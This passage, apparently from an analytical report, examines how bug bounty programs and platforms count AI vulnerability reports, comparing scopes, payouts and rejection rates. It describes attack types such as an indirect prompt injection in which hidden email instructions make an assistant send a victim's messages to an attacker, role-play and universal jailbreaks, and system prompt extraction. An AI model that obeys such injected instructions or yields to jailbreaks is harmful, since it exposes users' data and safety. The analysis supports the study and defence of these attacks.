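Bugcrowd (2026) gives no AI submission count either in its announcement of the 2026 edition of *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*. The headline, "AI Adoption Climbs to 82%", refers to the share of hackers who use AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. That figure concerns AI-assisted reports, not AI vulnerability reports. The data come from surveys and interviews with more than 2,000 people.

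Of the hackers surveyed, 65% had chosen not to disclose vulnerabilities because they lacked a clear way to report them. This is a share of people, so someone who withheld one flaw and reported fifty counts as much as someone who withheld them all. The figure therefore can't be used as $p_{\text{report}}$ in the formula for the expected count. But it suggests that opening new reporting channels could raise the number of reports even if researchers found no more flaws than before.

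If Bugcrowd publishes an AI count, its size will depend on whether "valid" includes duplicates. In a tool that forecasts the results of a bounty program, Bugcrowd counts unresolved, resolved and duplicate submissions as valid, but only unresolved and resolved ones as unique. In the earlier example, 20 fixed flaws, 10 awaiting a fix and 25 duplicates of these would give 55 valid submissions and 30 unique ones. Someone comparing the 55 with another platform's count of unique flaws would overstate Bugcrowd's number by 83%. Bugcrowd may use a different definition in its annual reports.

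### Google's first AI figures

Google runs its own programs, and its early AI figures are more concrete than HackerOne's. In a review of 2024, Google (2025) said it had received over 150 reports in its first year of AI bug bounties and had paid over $55,000 for them so far. It said one in six had led to key improvements.

Google received the 150 reports, but it presumably rejected some of them. One in six is about 25 reports, but this isn't an acceptance rate, because Google could have accepted and paid for a report that led to only a minor fix, or accepted two reports that led to the same improvement. The number of valid reports therefore can't be calculated from these figures.

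Google counts different things for its other products. In 2024 it counted 337 "unique, valid" security bugs in Chrome. Its cloud program triaged over 400 reports in its first few months and identified over 200 unique vulnerabilities, or roughly one for every two reports. Chrome's 337 bugs had passed triage, but some of the 150 AI reports may not have, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

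Google also ran a live hacking event on language model products, which produced 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards. These rewards must be separate from the $55,000 paid through the regular program, since they exceed it. The event paid an average of about $2,500 per report, while the regular program got four times as many reports and paid about $370 per report received.

The date of this event is unclear. In the same review, Google says it held two of its invitation-only "bugSWAT" events in 2024, in Las Vegas and Málaga, and doesn't describe either as a language model event. The $87,000 may therefore be from another year, which makes it harder to calculate how much AI payouts grew in 2025.

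### Google's $890,000 in 2025

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts total rewards at over $17 million, up more than 40% from 2024. heise online's *Google*, an article on the year's payouts, reports $890,000 in rewards for AI vulnerabilities, or about 5% of the total. On HackerOne, AI rewards made up about 2.6% of payouts in the year to June 2025. Google's higher share doesn't show that its products have more flaws, because Google is a single company with many AI products, while HackerOne's total covers many companies that may have none.

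Google reported that researchers at its first dedicated AI bugSWAT, held in Tokyo in April 2025, filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. If that sum is part of the $890,000, a single event supplied about 45% of the year's AI payouts. Google's four bugSWAT events in 2025 together paid about $2.95 million, only 17% of its rewards across all products. AI payouts therefore depended much more on events than Google's payouts in general.

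Without the Tokyo event, Google's AI total would have been about $490,000. If everything else stays the same the next year, its AI payouts will fall by 45% with no such event and rise by 45% with two. Neither change would be evidence of how many flaws its AI products have.

The share that came from events may be even higher than 45%. Researchers at a later bugSWAT in Mexico City also tested AI products, along with Android and cloud services, and filed 107 reports, which earned $566,000. Google didn't say how much of this was for AI.

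The growth in AI payouts depends heavily on the baseline. This table is based on the assumptions that the $890,000 includes Tokyo and that the earlier language model event belongs in the base year.

| Comparison | Base year | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI rewards | $142,000 | $890,000 | 6.3 |
| AI rewards without the two AI events | $55,000 | $490,000 | 8.9 |
| Regular program, then all AI rewards | $55,000 | $890,000 | 16.2 |

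A reader could easily make the mistake in the last row, which compares a total without an event to a total with one. The other two rows are defensible but measure different things. If Google counted the Tokyo event separately in 2025, as it did the earlier event, the growth factors would be 9.1 with events and 16.2 without them.

Growth in payouts also overstates growth in the number of reports. From the language model event to Tokyo, total rewards rose by a factor of about 4.6 (400 / 87), while the number of reports doubled. The rest of the increase came from the average reward per report, which rose by a factor of 2.3 to about $5,700.

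For the same reason, the $890,000 can't give a useful estimate of the number of AI reports. The other $490,000 would cover about 86 reports at Tokyo's average, or about 1,300 at the earlier regular program's average of roughly $370 per report.

Press accounts also differ from Google's review on what Google counted in Tokyo. heise online and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* both reported that the event produced 70 *valid* reports, but Google's review has only "reports filed". The press may have taken "valid" from the longer version of the review, which Google refers readers to for details of each program. Until that is clear, it is safest to treat 70 as the number of submissions.

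### The dedicated AI program

In October 2025 Google opened a separate program for AI flaws, which it had previously handled in its program for abuse. News sites gave three different accounts of its payouts:

- heise online reported $390,000 from the dedicated program, within an AI total of $890,000.
- TechRadar reported $350,000 from the dedicated program, within the same total.
- SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributed the whole $890,000 to the dedicated program.

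SecurityWeek's version is hard to reconcile with the dates, because if the $890,000 includes the Tokyo event in April, a program that opened in October can't have paid all of it unless Google credited earlier rewards to the new program. Google's review gives neither the AI total nor the program's share, so it doesn't show whether $350,000 or $390,000 is right. Subtraction doesn't show this either, since both figures leave money for the rest of the year. It is best to quote the range of $350,000 to $390,000 and use the $890,000 for all AI rewards.

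With either number, monthly spending seems to have risen a lot after the launch. Subtracting Tokyo and the dedicated program leaves $100,000 to $140,000 for other AI rewards. If Google paid this from January to September, it was spending about $11,000 to $16,000 a month outside Tokyo. The dedicated program paid about $117,000 to $130,000 a month from October to December, 7 to 12 times as much.

This calculation is rough because some of the later money may have come from the Mexico City event, and some may have been for reports researchers sent before the launch. But the new program came with clearer rules on scope and rewards, which are a more plausible reason for such a sudden change than a deterioration of Google's AI products.

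The move also affects figures for the old program. In 2024 the abuse program paid over $290,000. In 2025, according to SecurityWeek, it paid $482,000 for flaws unrelated to AI, an apparent rise of 66%. But if the $290,000 included the $55,000 for AI reports, the comparable 2024 figure is $235,000 and the rise is 105%. Readers who look only at the AI program would miss this rapid growth in other abuse rewards.

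What counts as "AI" is also uncertain. According to SecurityWeek, the dedicated program covers the Gemini apps, AI features in products such as AI Studio, and other AI integrations with certain exceptions. But Google's Chrome program now has reward categories for AI features too. Researchers also found errors in how Android devices run Gemini, including a way around the lock screen, and news sites reported these under the Android program. If Google left such rewards out of the $890,000, the total is less than what it paid for flaws in AI products.

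### Other definitions and overlapping totals

A vendor's definitions could exclude reports that another program would accept. Microsoft (2023), for example, requires an injected command to change the model's behavior substantially, such as by making it perform a completely different task, so merely injecting irrelevant information doesn't count. Microsoft also treats prompt injection as part of a broader category, command injection, because an attacker could use a specially crafted image instead of text. A Microsoft count of "command injection" could therefore include attacks that another program's count of text-based prompt injection leaves out.

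Microsoft has another category for small changes to valid inputs that make a model give wrong outputs. It applies mainly to systems that make decisions, such as a fraud detector that someone might trick into approving a transaction by altering it slightly. The four entries in Bugcrowd's first AI category all concerned language models, so none was written for such attacks. A program whose only AI entries were these four would have had to classify a flaw in a fraud detector under another category.

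A platform can also count everything that researchers find in an AI product, including conventional flaws. *Mitigating AI cybersecurity risks with Bug Bounty Programs*, from the bounty platform YesWeHack, says that conventional vulnerabilities still account for most validated findings on AI assets. Its examples include cross-site scripting in an AI feature and an unsecured database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. If 60 of 100 findings on AI products are conventional, a count by product gives 100, while a count of AI-specific flaws gives 40. A program's high count of AI vulnerabilities could therefore consist mostly of conventional flaws in components such as login pages and databases.

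Labeling matters less on platforms that specialize in AI, such as huntr and 0din, because nearly every report there concerns an AI product. But their totals, like figures from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, still depend on which products and flaws each program accepts. A reward total from one of these three vendors can be compared with Google's $890,000 if the periods match and both totals treat events the same way, but not with a platform's growth in valid reports.

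Adding up totals from several publishers can count the same report twice. Bugcrowd lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies it has worked with, so a report could appear in both a vendor's total and Bugcrowd's. Payments can also overlap. Since 2024, researchers have been able to receive Google's rewards through Bugcrowd, even for reports they sent directly to Google. If Bugcrowd includes those payments in its totals, some of its payouts are for reports it never triaged.

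The table lists the main figures with the information needed to compare them. The last column refers to AI reports only.

| Publisher | Unit | Period | What counts as AI | Submissions and rejections disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, 2025 edition | Growth in valid reports, and rewards | July 2024 to June 2025 | Ten OWASP risks, covering security and safety | Neither |
| Bugcrowd, 2025 report | Percentage changes by flaw type | One year | No AI category in the main results | Neither |
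| Bugcrowd, 2026 report | Survey answers | Published January 2026 | Hackers' use of AI tools | Neither |
| Google, early AI bounties | Reports received, and rewards | First year of the bounties | Generative AI products | Over 150 submissions, no rejections |
| Google, Tokyo event | Reports filed, and rewards | April 2025 | AI products tested at the event | Over 70 submissions, no rejections |
| Google, all AI rewards | Dollars paid | 2025 | AI vulnerabilities, with unclear treatment of Chrome and Android | Neither for the full year |

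## Checking which model behaviors a program accepts

A count of zero valid reports is evidence about a product only if the program accepts that type of finding. If a company doesn't accept jailbreaks, its count of valid jailbreak reports will be zero even if all of its chatbots are easy to jailbreak. In the formula for the expected count, $p_{\text{scope}}$ is zero for those findings, so the expected count is zero whatever the other probabilities are.

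Publishing the rejected submissions would only partly fix this, because researchers read the rules before deciding what to send. Suppose 200 people jailbreak a chatbot whose bug bounty program excludes jailbreaks. 170 see the exclusion and don't report anything, and the other 30 send a report anyway. The program then has no valid reports and 30 out-of-scope ones, so publishing both counts would still leave out 170 of the people who jailbroke the chatbot.

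### Where five sets of rules draw the line

Most programs decide whether to accept an attack mainly by whether it harms someone other than the attacker, so indirect prompt injection is usually in scope and direct prompt injection usually isn't. News coverage tends to omit this distinction. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both reported that prompt injections were outside the scope of the program Google opened in October 2025, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed them among the flaws the program covers.

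According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, one of Google's examples of a qualifying attack is a prompt injection that makes the model summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Google excludes content problems, such as a user getting the model to give a forbidden answer in their own chat.

The table compares Google's AI program with OpenAI's two programs, Microsoft's bounties for its Copilot assistants and Anthropic's public bounty.

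| Program | Jailbreaks | Direct injection | Indirect injection that acts or leaks data | Harmful content | System prompt disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security (2023 launch rules) | Out | Out without a verifiable security impact | In if the impact is verifiable | Out | Not named, probably out on its own |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Out | In for a few outcomes only | In | Out without a demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Not named, might count as proprietary information |
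| Google AI program (October 2025) | Out | Out if it affects only content in the user's own session | In | Out | Not among the main categories |
| Microsoft Copilot (May 2026) | Usually no bounty | Out without a security impact on other users | In | Microsoft may investigate, with no severity rating | Out |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Out | Not named | Not named | Out | Not named |

When OpenAI's security program opened on Bugcrowd in 2023, its rules excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a directly verifiable security impact, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. A prompt injection that leaks someone's data could qualify under this rule, but an offensive answer couldn't.

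OpenAI (2026) added the Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent (an AI product that can take actions), if the attack works at least half the time. A user's own prompt can also qualify, for example if it makes a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning. OpenAI may move reports between this program and its security bug bounty, so a low count in one could mean that the reports ended up in the other.

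Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. SecurityWeek's list of qualifying attacks for the new program doesn't include system prompt extraction, although Google can still accept other security problems at its discretion.

Microsoft says that extracting a system prompt is "not considered to be a vulnerability", but HackerOne has a category for system prompt leakage, and that category grew 557% in two years. The same chatbot transcript could therefore count toward HackerOne's total but not Microsoft's.

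Microsoft's bounty rules also exclude flaws in OpenAI's models, which Microsoft tells researchers to report directly to OpenAI. Microsoft typically pays no bounty for types of vulnerability for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. If it starts work on a general defense against some kind of injection, the number of paid reports of that kind may drop well before the defense exists.

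Anthropic limits its public bounty to vulnerabilities in "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with what its models say. The May 2026 policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so researchers have to infer how Anthropic would treat it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is supposed to get the user's approval before the model runs commands, and Anthropic accepts reports of ways around that permission prompt. An injection therefore probably qualifies if it gets past a software check like this one, but probably not if it only changes what Claude writes.

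### Why vendors exclude content problems

OpenAI's original reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that solving them often takes substantial research. It took a similar position on the Safety Bug Bounty. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the company said it wanted to reward bug fixes and couldn't reward requests for general product improvements.

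A prompt can be reworded in many ways, so a program that paid for each version that still worked could receive hundreds of reports about one underlying weakness.

Google also argues that a bounty program is the wrong format for content problems. It asks users to report these through a feature in the product, and wants the reports to include the model, the context and other metadata. This seems sensible for improving a model, since a developer can learn from thousands of bad answers without an analyst reproducing each one. But those reports don't go through the bounty program's triage, so the program's count of valid reports will miss them.

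The same vendors accept indirect injection, which may never have a complete fix either, so the lack of a discrete fix can't be the whole explanation. The more important difference is probably that indirect injection has a victim. If an attacker uses it to steal someone's email, the vendor can identify what went wrong and usually block that route, for example by preventing the assistant from sending data to unknown addresses. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot for their own purposes, there is often no such step to block, and the harm depends on what the user does with the answer.

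Some answers could still do great harm to people outside the conversation. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that vendors should at least pay for findings where a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Internal testing will miss some of these cases, and many people already look for them and post the results on social media for fun. Paying for private reports would give them a reason to tell the vendor instead.

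This argument is strongest for a small number of very dangerous topics. It is weaker for profanity or for information that anyone can find with a search engine, and OpenAI lists both as examples of jailbreaks it won't reward. A program could accept jailbreaks on the dangerous topics and reject the others, but it would then need people qualified to judge whether an answer about a pathogen, for example, is accurate and hard to find elsewhere.

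The forum post also says that OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and that the program started in July 2025, well before the public launch. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but it also lists two other possibilities: few researchers knew about the program, or OpenAI was strict about which reports it accepted. The number of submissions would help distinguish between these explanations. Six rewards from 10 submissions would suggest that few people were reporting anything, whereas six from 1,000 would point to exclusions, duplicates or poor reports.

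Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell which model behaviors a program accepts. In 2023, OpenAI barred researchers from publicly disclosing vulnerabilities they had submitted to its security program. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, objected that issues OpenAI chose not to fix could still pose a significant risk and that the public should know about them.

### Private bounties for biological-risk jailbreaks

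OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through separate programs that researchers can join only by invitation or application. Researchers in these programs look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many questions instead of just one.

A fixed test makes a universal jailbreak much easier to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required researchers to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from an empty chat and without triggering moderation. A prompt that worked on only nine questions wasn't a universal jailbreak, though OpenAI could give a smaller award for partial success. Fixing the questions avoids much of the problem with variants, because rewording a prompt doesn't create a new question.

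An earlier round, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered only ChatGPT agent. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into an ongoing private program. Accepted applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement and join a dedicated platform. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope, so counts from before and after that date cover different sets of models.

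The number of rewards is also a poor measure of how many jailbreaks exist. In the GPT-5 round, the top prize was for the first universal jailbreak. If 20 teams had each found a different one, OpenAI would still have paid only one top prize.

Anthropic's private bounties are more likely to appear in a platform's totals. Anthropic ran an invitation-only program with HackerOne and expanded it in August 2024 to cover attacks on an unreleased safety system. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the program as a private one on its platform. According to the forum post, Anthropic held another round in May 2025, which the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes as another test of an unreleased system.

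Both rounds fall within the year covered by HackerOne's 2025 edition, which draws on all active customer programs, so HackerOne may have counted some of the jailbreaks as safety issues or prompt injection. The effect on its total was probably small, because even 50 accepted jailbreaks would be only 2% to 3% of the estimated increase of 1,500 to 2,500 AI reports. But any it counted would be flaws in a system the public couldn't yet use, so they wouldn't show how common flaws are in released products.

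OpenAI took applications for the GPT-5 round through its own portal. Neither Bugcrowd nor HackerOne has published figures that identify results from OpenAI's biological-risk bounties, and those results may never appear in any aggregate statistics.

### Following two findings through the rules

Suppose a researcher finds the same two problems in products from all four vendors. The first is an indirect injection. The researcher emails hidden instructions to a test account, and when the account's owner asks an AI assistant to summarize the inbox, the assistant follows them and sends recent messages to an outside address. The second is a jailbreak, in which a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin through role-play. Both work every time, and nobody has reported either before.

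| Rule set | Email leak | Likely label for the leak | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Counts if OpenAI routes it here | Unauthorized access to data | Doesn't count |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Counts if OpenAI keeps it here | Third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration | Doesn't count |
| Google | Counts | Sensitive data exfiltration | Doesn't count, goes to in-product feedback |
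| Microsoft | Counts | Prompt injection | Possibly a content issue, probably no bounty |
| Anthropic | Probably counts if a software check failed | Not specified | Doesn't count, goes to a separate email address |

The public bounty programs would record three or four email leaks and probably no jailbreaks, even though both problems exist at all four companies. These totals would reflect which reports the programs accept, so they wouldn't show that email leaks are common and jailbreaks rare.

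The labels could cause a further undercount. A search for "prompt injection" would find the Microsoft report and perhaps the OpenAI one, but it could miss Google's, because Google's category describes what the attacker gains rather than the method used. HackerOne's prompt injection figure could include at most Anthropic's report, because the other three vendors don't run these programs on HackerOne.

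Microsoft would rate the leak Critical if it required no action from the victim, and Important if it required some. The rating here depends on whether Microsoft counts asking for a summary as user interaction. Microsoft's content categories include chemical and biological information that isn't readily available to the public, so the company might also investigate the jailbreak. But these content issues have no severity rating, and under its bounty rules at the end of 2024, Microsoft paid only for issues rated Critical or Important.

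The jailbreak would probably not qualify for the private programs either, because it gets the model to answer only one question about one toxin, and a universal jailbreak has to work across a whole set of questions.

Public vulnerability databases would give another count. A CVE is a public identifier for a vulnerability, and researchers often count CVEs to measure trends. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes an "AI command injection" flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in files or emails could manipulate the assistant's summaries and possibly disclose information. That flaw has its own CVE, but OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to problems on its own servers. If the same flaw affected Copilot and ChatGPT, a CVE count could show one flaw at Microsoft and none at OpenAI.

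### How a scope change creates a jump

A new rule can increase the number of accepted reports even when researchers send the same things as before. Suppose a vendor receives 10 reports a month of injections that leak data and 30 of jailbreaks. All of them describe real behavior, but the vendor doesn't accept jailbreaks until July 1 of the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
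| Data-leak reports received | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Jailbreak reports received | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Jailbreak reports accepted | 0 | 180 | 360 |
| Total valid reports | 120 | 300 | 480 |
| Change from previous year | – | +150% | +60% |

The annual figures make a single decision look like two years of rapid growth because the new rule applied to only half of the second year. Monthly figures would show a single step from 10 to 40. The step may be less sharp in practice. Anthropic, for example, applies the old policy to vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before an update, so triagers may use two sets of rules for a while.

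The best correction is to count only reports that both the old and new rules would accept. In the example, this gives 120 reports a year, with no growth. The vendor can do this if it has kept its rejected reports and labeled them well. Outsiders usually can't, but they can compare old versions of the rules and mark the dates when they changed.

Small changes in wording can matter. At the end of 2024, Microsoft's Copilot rules excluded injections that led to decisions affecting only the attacker or produced content shown only to the attacker. By May 2026, the exclusion covered any injection without "a security impact on users other than the attacker". An injection that makes Copilot show a victim a misleading but harmless summary falls under the second wording but not the first. (The severity requirement may have ruled out payment in either case.)

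The rule on system prompts also became broader. The older version excluded cases where the model only "supposedly" leaked its prompt, meaning that it made one up. The newer version excludes all attacks that aim to leak the prompt. If reports of leaked prompts fell at Microsoft over this period, the new wording could explain the drop.

Google's rules changed in the other direction. The scope table from Google (2023) covered hidden injections that change a victim's account or property, and much of the same wording was still in force in early 2025. It did not separately list injections that only copy the victim's data, so a researcher who found an email leak had to rely on the general provision for other security issues. The program from October 2025 has a category for such leaks. As with Bugcrowd's AI category, the number of reports in it would rise from zero even if Google had been accepting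 these leaks all along.

Changes to the program itself can have the same effect. Anthropic closed its vulnerability disclosure program and told researchers to send everything to its bounty program. Both were on HackerOne, so the move alone would increase the total for bounty programs but not the total across all HackerOne programs. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) presented its changes as a way to encourage broader participation. If more people did participate, that alone would have increased the number of reports.

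HackerOne customers can choose between closed and open scope. According to HackerOne's *Security Page Updates*, a program with closed scope, the default, accepts only reports about listed assets, while one with open scope also accepts and rewards reports about the company's unlisted assets. A company that switches from closed to open scope may start to receive valid reports about a chatbot it never listed.

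### Do updated scopes quadruple submissions?

HackerOne has reported that programs with recently updated scopes get over four times more submissions. This comparison can't show that updating a scope causes the difference, because programs that update probably differ in size and activity from those that don't. If updating did cause it, scope changes could explain much of the growth in AI reports.

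Suppose HackerOne hosts 200 large programs that each get 100 submissions a year and 800 small ones that each get 10, and that updating a program's scope has no effect on submissions. Large companies release products more often and have more staff to maintain their scopes, so 140 of the large programs have updated recently, compared with 60 of the small ones.

| | Large programs | Small programs | Total submissions | Submissions per program |
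|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated recently | 140 | 60 | 14,600 | 73 |
| Not updated recently | 60 | 740 | 13,400 | 17 |

The programs that updated get 4.4 times as many submissions per program, only because more of them are large. This kind of difference is likely because HackerOne recommends open scope to top-tier programs that are "further along in their security journey".

Receiving many submissions could also lead a program's staff to update its scope, because the submissions reveal gaps and ambiguities. New programs may add to the difference if HackerOne counts their newly written scopes as recently updated, because researchers often hurry to test a new target before others find the easy flaws.

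Updating a program's scope surely has some effect on submissions when it adds products that researchers want to test. To measure that effect, HackerOne could follow the same programs before and after an update and compare them with programs of similar size and age that didn't change their scopes. If the updated programs went from 60 to 90 submissions a month while the others went from 60 to 75, the update would account for a rise of about 20% (90 / 75 = 1.2). HackerOne would also need to separate updates that added AI products from those that removed something or corrected a web address, and to count valid reports as well as submissions, since a wider scope may mostly attract reports that triagers reject.

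## Accounting for duplicates and rejected reports

Triage may reject a submission even when it is within a program's scope, and a platform that publishes only its valid reports hides how often this happens. The number of valid reports equals the number of submissions multiplied by the share that triage accepts, so a rise in either can increase it. HackerOne's 540% rise in valid prompt injection reports means there were 6.4 times as many as before. The table shows three hypothetical ways to produce that increase.

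| Growth in submissions | Share accepted, before and after | Growth in valid reports | A plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 6.4 | 20%, then 20% | × 6.4 | More people testing, with the same success as before |
| × 3.2 | 20%, then 40% | × 6.4 | Better reports, easier targets or more lenient triage |
| × 12.8 | 20%, then 10% | × 6.4 | A flood of mostly poor submissions that also contains real findings |

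HackerOne hasn't published the number of prompt injection submissions, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to what happened.

### Why most rejections don't show that a product is sound

Programs reject submissions for at least five reasons. Only a rejection for a false claim is evidence that the reported flaw doesn't exist. The last column breaks down the 80 rejections by reason for a hypothetical program that received 100 submissions and accepted 20.

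| Reason for rejection | Does the flaw exist? | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | No | 15 |
| Out of scope | Often | 25 |
| No demonstrated impact | Something misbehaves, but triage saw no harm in it | 15 |
| Not reproduced | Unknown | 10 |
| Already known | Yes, if the original report was valid | 15 |

Triage showed that only 15 of these 100 submissions were wrong, although 80 were not counted as valid. The 20 valid reports and 15 duplicates describe real flaws, and up to 50 others might, so between 35% and 85% of the submissions describe a real flaw. A false report is evidence only about its own claim. For example, rejecting a report of an invented memory error in a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot resists prompt injection.

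Some reports are rejected because they omit required information. Under the HackerOne policy of Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, staff close a report as Not Applicable if it doesn't name the affected version, even though the researcher may well have found a real flaw. Nextcloud also excludes denial of service, meaning attacks that make a service unavailable, but it still acknowledges people who report it.

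The curl project, which makes a widely used free tool for transferring data over networks, publishes unusually detailed results. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described a report about how curl checks a website's certificate when the site's name starts with a dot. The bug was real, and the project fixed it in December 2025, but an attack needed such an unlikely series of conditions that the project refused to call it a vulnerability. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which handles disputes over CVEs, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026. Curl counts the report as a bug without security impact, so it isn't included in the total of valid reports.

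Stenberg has published a full breakdown for three batches of findings. *curl bug-bounty stats* covers the bounty program from April 2019 to about late 2024. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* and *curl on OSS-Scanner* describe the other two, which are scans with AI tools from Anthropic.

| Batch | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
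| Bounty program, 2019 to 2024 | 477, one still open | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |
| Scan with the Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The bounty program and OSS Scanner had similar shares of confirmed vulnerabilities (15% and 11%), but 35% of the bounty program's findings and 91% of the scanner's identified a real problem. Someone who saw only the shares of confirmed vulnerabilities would probably conclude that the scanner's findings were slightly worse, even though nearly all of them gave the project something to fix. The project has also been raising its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the scanner's 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a few years earlier, which would have narrowed the gap between 11% and 91%.

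### The flood of AI-assisted submissions

In April, HackerOne (2026) announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year, to a record in March. It said the share of findings it confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. At that rate, for every 100 submissions the year before, there would now be 176. Confirmed findings would have risen from 25 to 44, and the rest from 75 to 132. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague cited the steady rate as evidence that the increase wasn't just noise.

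HackerOne's annual total of valid reports rose only 9%, to 92,194, in the year to June 2026. If submissions had grown 76% over that year at a constant acceptance rate, the total would have been about 149,000. The 76% may compare only a month or a quarter with the same period a year earlier. Some of the spring's submissions may also still have been awaiting triage in June, or "confirmed exploitable" may mean something different from "valid". In any case, the 76% isn't a usable estimate of annual growth in valid reports.

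Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that somewhat more than 15% of submissions to the curl project were confirmed vulnerabilities in earlier years, but that the rate fell below 5% from the start of 2025. He blamed both "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking reports of flaws that don't exist, and a decline in reports that weren't obviously slop. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

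Most of the two-thirds drop in the confirmation rate came from extra submissions, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities may have fallen by only about a quarter. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that reports were arriving at more than one a day, double the pace of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. This implies very roughly 80 reports in 2024 and 180 in 2025. Confirmation rates of 15% in 2024 and 5% in 2025 would then give about 12 confirmed vulnerabilities in the first year and 9 in the second.

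The rate then recovered, even though researchers used more AI than before. The curl project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards, after a month of taking reports through GitHub. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April almost every report involved AI and slop was no longer a problem. The confirmed rate was back to about 15% or 16%, with twice as many reports.

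When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had just stopped paying for reports, and in January he had suspected that money was a big part of the problem. However, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. The end of curl's rewards can't explain the trend at those projects, so better AI tools probably account for much of the improvement.

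Researchers were using AI both when curl's acceptance rate was at its lowest and when it returned to normal. The share of reports written with AI is therefore a poor guide to how many of them are valid, at least without knowing which year's tools the researchers used.

A newer rule will make curl's HackerOne figures misleading in the other direction. Since October 26, 2026, the project has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public GitHub page. If a researcher sends one to HackerOne, the project closes it as Informative and asks the researcher to resubmit it on GitHub. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, and the project published only two high-severity vulnerabilities between 2021 and September 2026. A count of curl's valid HackerOne reports that excludes Informative ones will probably drop to almost zero, even as the project continues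 to confirm vulnerabilities on GitHub.

Two other programs stopped paying in spring 2026, for different reasons. Nextcloud, which had offered up to $10,000, announced on April 21 that it had discontinued its bounties, and a day later reworded this to "temporarily suspended". It cited a large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. Nextcloud still accepts and fixes valid reports, so its count of valid reports did not necessarily fall to zero when its payouts did.

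The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded program for open-source software that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on March 27. In its notice, the program said that AI-assisted research was finding more flaws than open-source projects had the capacity to fix. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, attributed the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, but the program paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and disclosed. It stopped mainly because of the number of real flaws, unlike Nextcloud, which stopped paying because too many reports were bad.

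Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) covers a bounty program for WordPress, the website software. The share of reports in which researchers said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66% in the months after late November 2025. Total volume rose 453% from October, to 5.53 times its earlier level. If the 16% also held in October, reports without declared AI use rose from 84 to about 188 for every 100 reports in October (5.53 × 34). That increase suggests either that some researchers didn't mention their AI tools or that something besides AI was bringing in reports.

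These figures cover flaws in a file transfer tool, file-sharing software, open-source projects and WordPress, not in AI products. HackerOne's totals do include AI products, but it gave no separate rate for them, and they make up too little of the platform to affect the overall rate much. If 4% of submissions concerned AI products and their acceptance rate fell from 25% to 5%, the platform's rate would drop only from 25% to 24.2%, which HackerOne could reasonably describe as steady.

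### How a platform's rate and a project's rate can both be right

HackerOne's steady 25% and curl's fall to below 5% are compatible, partly because they cover different periods. Curl's rate fell in 2025 but had recovered by the time HackerOne published its figure.

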